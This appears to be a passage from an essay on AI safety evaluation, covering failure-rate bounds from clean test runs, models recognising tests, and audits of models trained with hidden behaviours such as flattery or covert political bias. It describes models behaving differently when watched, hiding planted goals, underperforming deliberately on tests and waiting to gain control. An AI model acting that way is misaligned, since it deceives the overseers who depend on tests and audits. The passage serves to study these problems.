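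Suppose that a model completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces limits of this kind to work published in 1934. The table multiplies each limit by a million uses, following the method in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026).

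| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

After 3,000 runs without a failure, an AI system's true failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 1,000. A rate of 1 in 1,000 would be excellent for a person but alarming for a program with a million users a day. Even so, 3,000 runs narrow the range of possible rates far more than the record of a small group of offenders does. None of the 11 men in the VRAG's lowest category was violent again, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

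The limit applies only to conditions like those tested. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes software that turns plain English into engineering models. The software succeeded in all 604 test cases, so its failure rate on a similar mixture of cases is probably below 0.5%. Likewise, 3,000 runs of one prompt give a limit for that prompt alone. A million users will try prompts that no tester thought of, and every copy of the model has the same weaknesses.

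Some failures are too rare for this approach. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest sampling more heavily from situations where failures are likely and then correcting for the oversampling, but this requires knowing which situations those are.

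### When a model can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Prisoners have reason to behave well before a parole hearing, and a model may also behave differently if it detects a test.

Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 transcripts of standard tests and real conversations, and asked it to tell them apart. It identified at least 98.9% of each group of tests and mistook 5.4% of the real conversations for tests. In tests designed to reveal misconduct, the model being tested mentioned the possibility of a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of its written reasoning, depending on the tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Replies to the cut-off conversations were much closer to real use on both measures, which is a strong reason to prefer such conversations to invented scenarios.

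*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a similar comparison for another model to judge whether its test results will carry over to ordinary use. The model mentioned testing about as often in most of its safety tests as in ordinary use. The exception was a set of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, where noticing the attempt may be useful. This method can only detect what a model writes down, so a low count doesn't prove that the model didn't notice it was being tested.

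A longer record would not fully solve the problem. A model that behaves well until it gains control of something valuable would have a spotless record up to that day, and its developers would probably cite that record when deciding to give it control. *In Search of Lost Time* treats bad character that stays hidden forever as harmless for practical purposes, which is reasonable for a model whose circumstances never change.

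### Scoring readings of a model's internals

If a model's behaviour can mislead, a reliable way to examine its internals would be useful. Meehl wanted clinicians who claimed to see exceptions to count how often they were right, and researchers have begun to keep the same count for tools that read models' internals.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses each time about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right.

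With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which sent the model many varied prompts and collected its responses, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped with the easiest group of models, raising the average success rate from 40.2% with conversation alone to 46.9%. With the models that had received the stronger training against confession, these tools slightly lowered the average success rate.

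Behavioural tools therefore did better overall, though not in every case. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts by conversation, and readings of the model's internals helped greatly. Two earlier contests mentioned by Sheshadri and colleagues also support looking beyond conversation, or at least don't rule it out. In one, three of four human teams, using a range of tools, found a model's hidden objective. In the other, behaviour alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

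The success rates leave out false alarms. An investigator could make nine false accusations and still be counted as successful if the tenth was correct, and every model in the set had a hidden fault. One tool, meant to make models more honest, often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have. If hidden faults are rare among real models, even a fairly low rate of false alarms would make most accusations false.

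Researchers had also planted the behaviours, and the planting may have left traces that natural faults would not. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used behaviour that arose without planting. For example, the model Gemma misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two labels from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They collected many such experiments and asked a second model to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given change would alter the behaviour. Sometimes the second model could also use one of three tools that read the first model's internals.

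None of the tools improved the predictions made by any of the three companies' models. The tools changed some answers, but made them worse about as often as they made them better. As with interviews of students, extra information that seemed relevant did not improve accuracy.

The test covered only tools that read a model's internals without altering them, and the main comparisons used two fairly small models. The researchers could check every answer by changing the prompt and running the model again, but developers use these tools for questions that are much harder to check, such as whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones. Better tools may pass, but until they do, a developer who relies on such a reading to declare a model safe can't say how often such readings are right.
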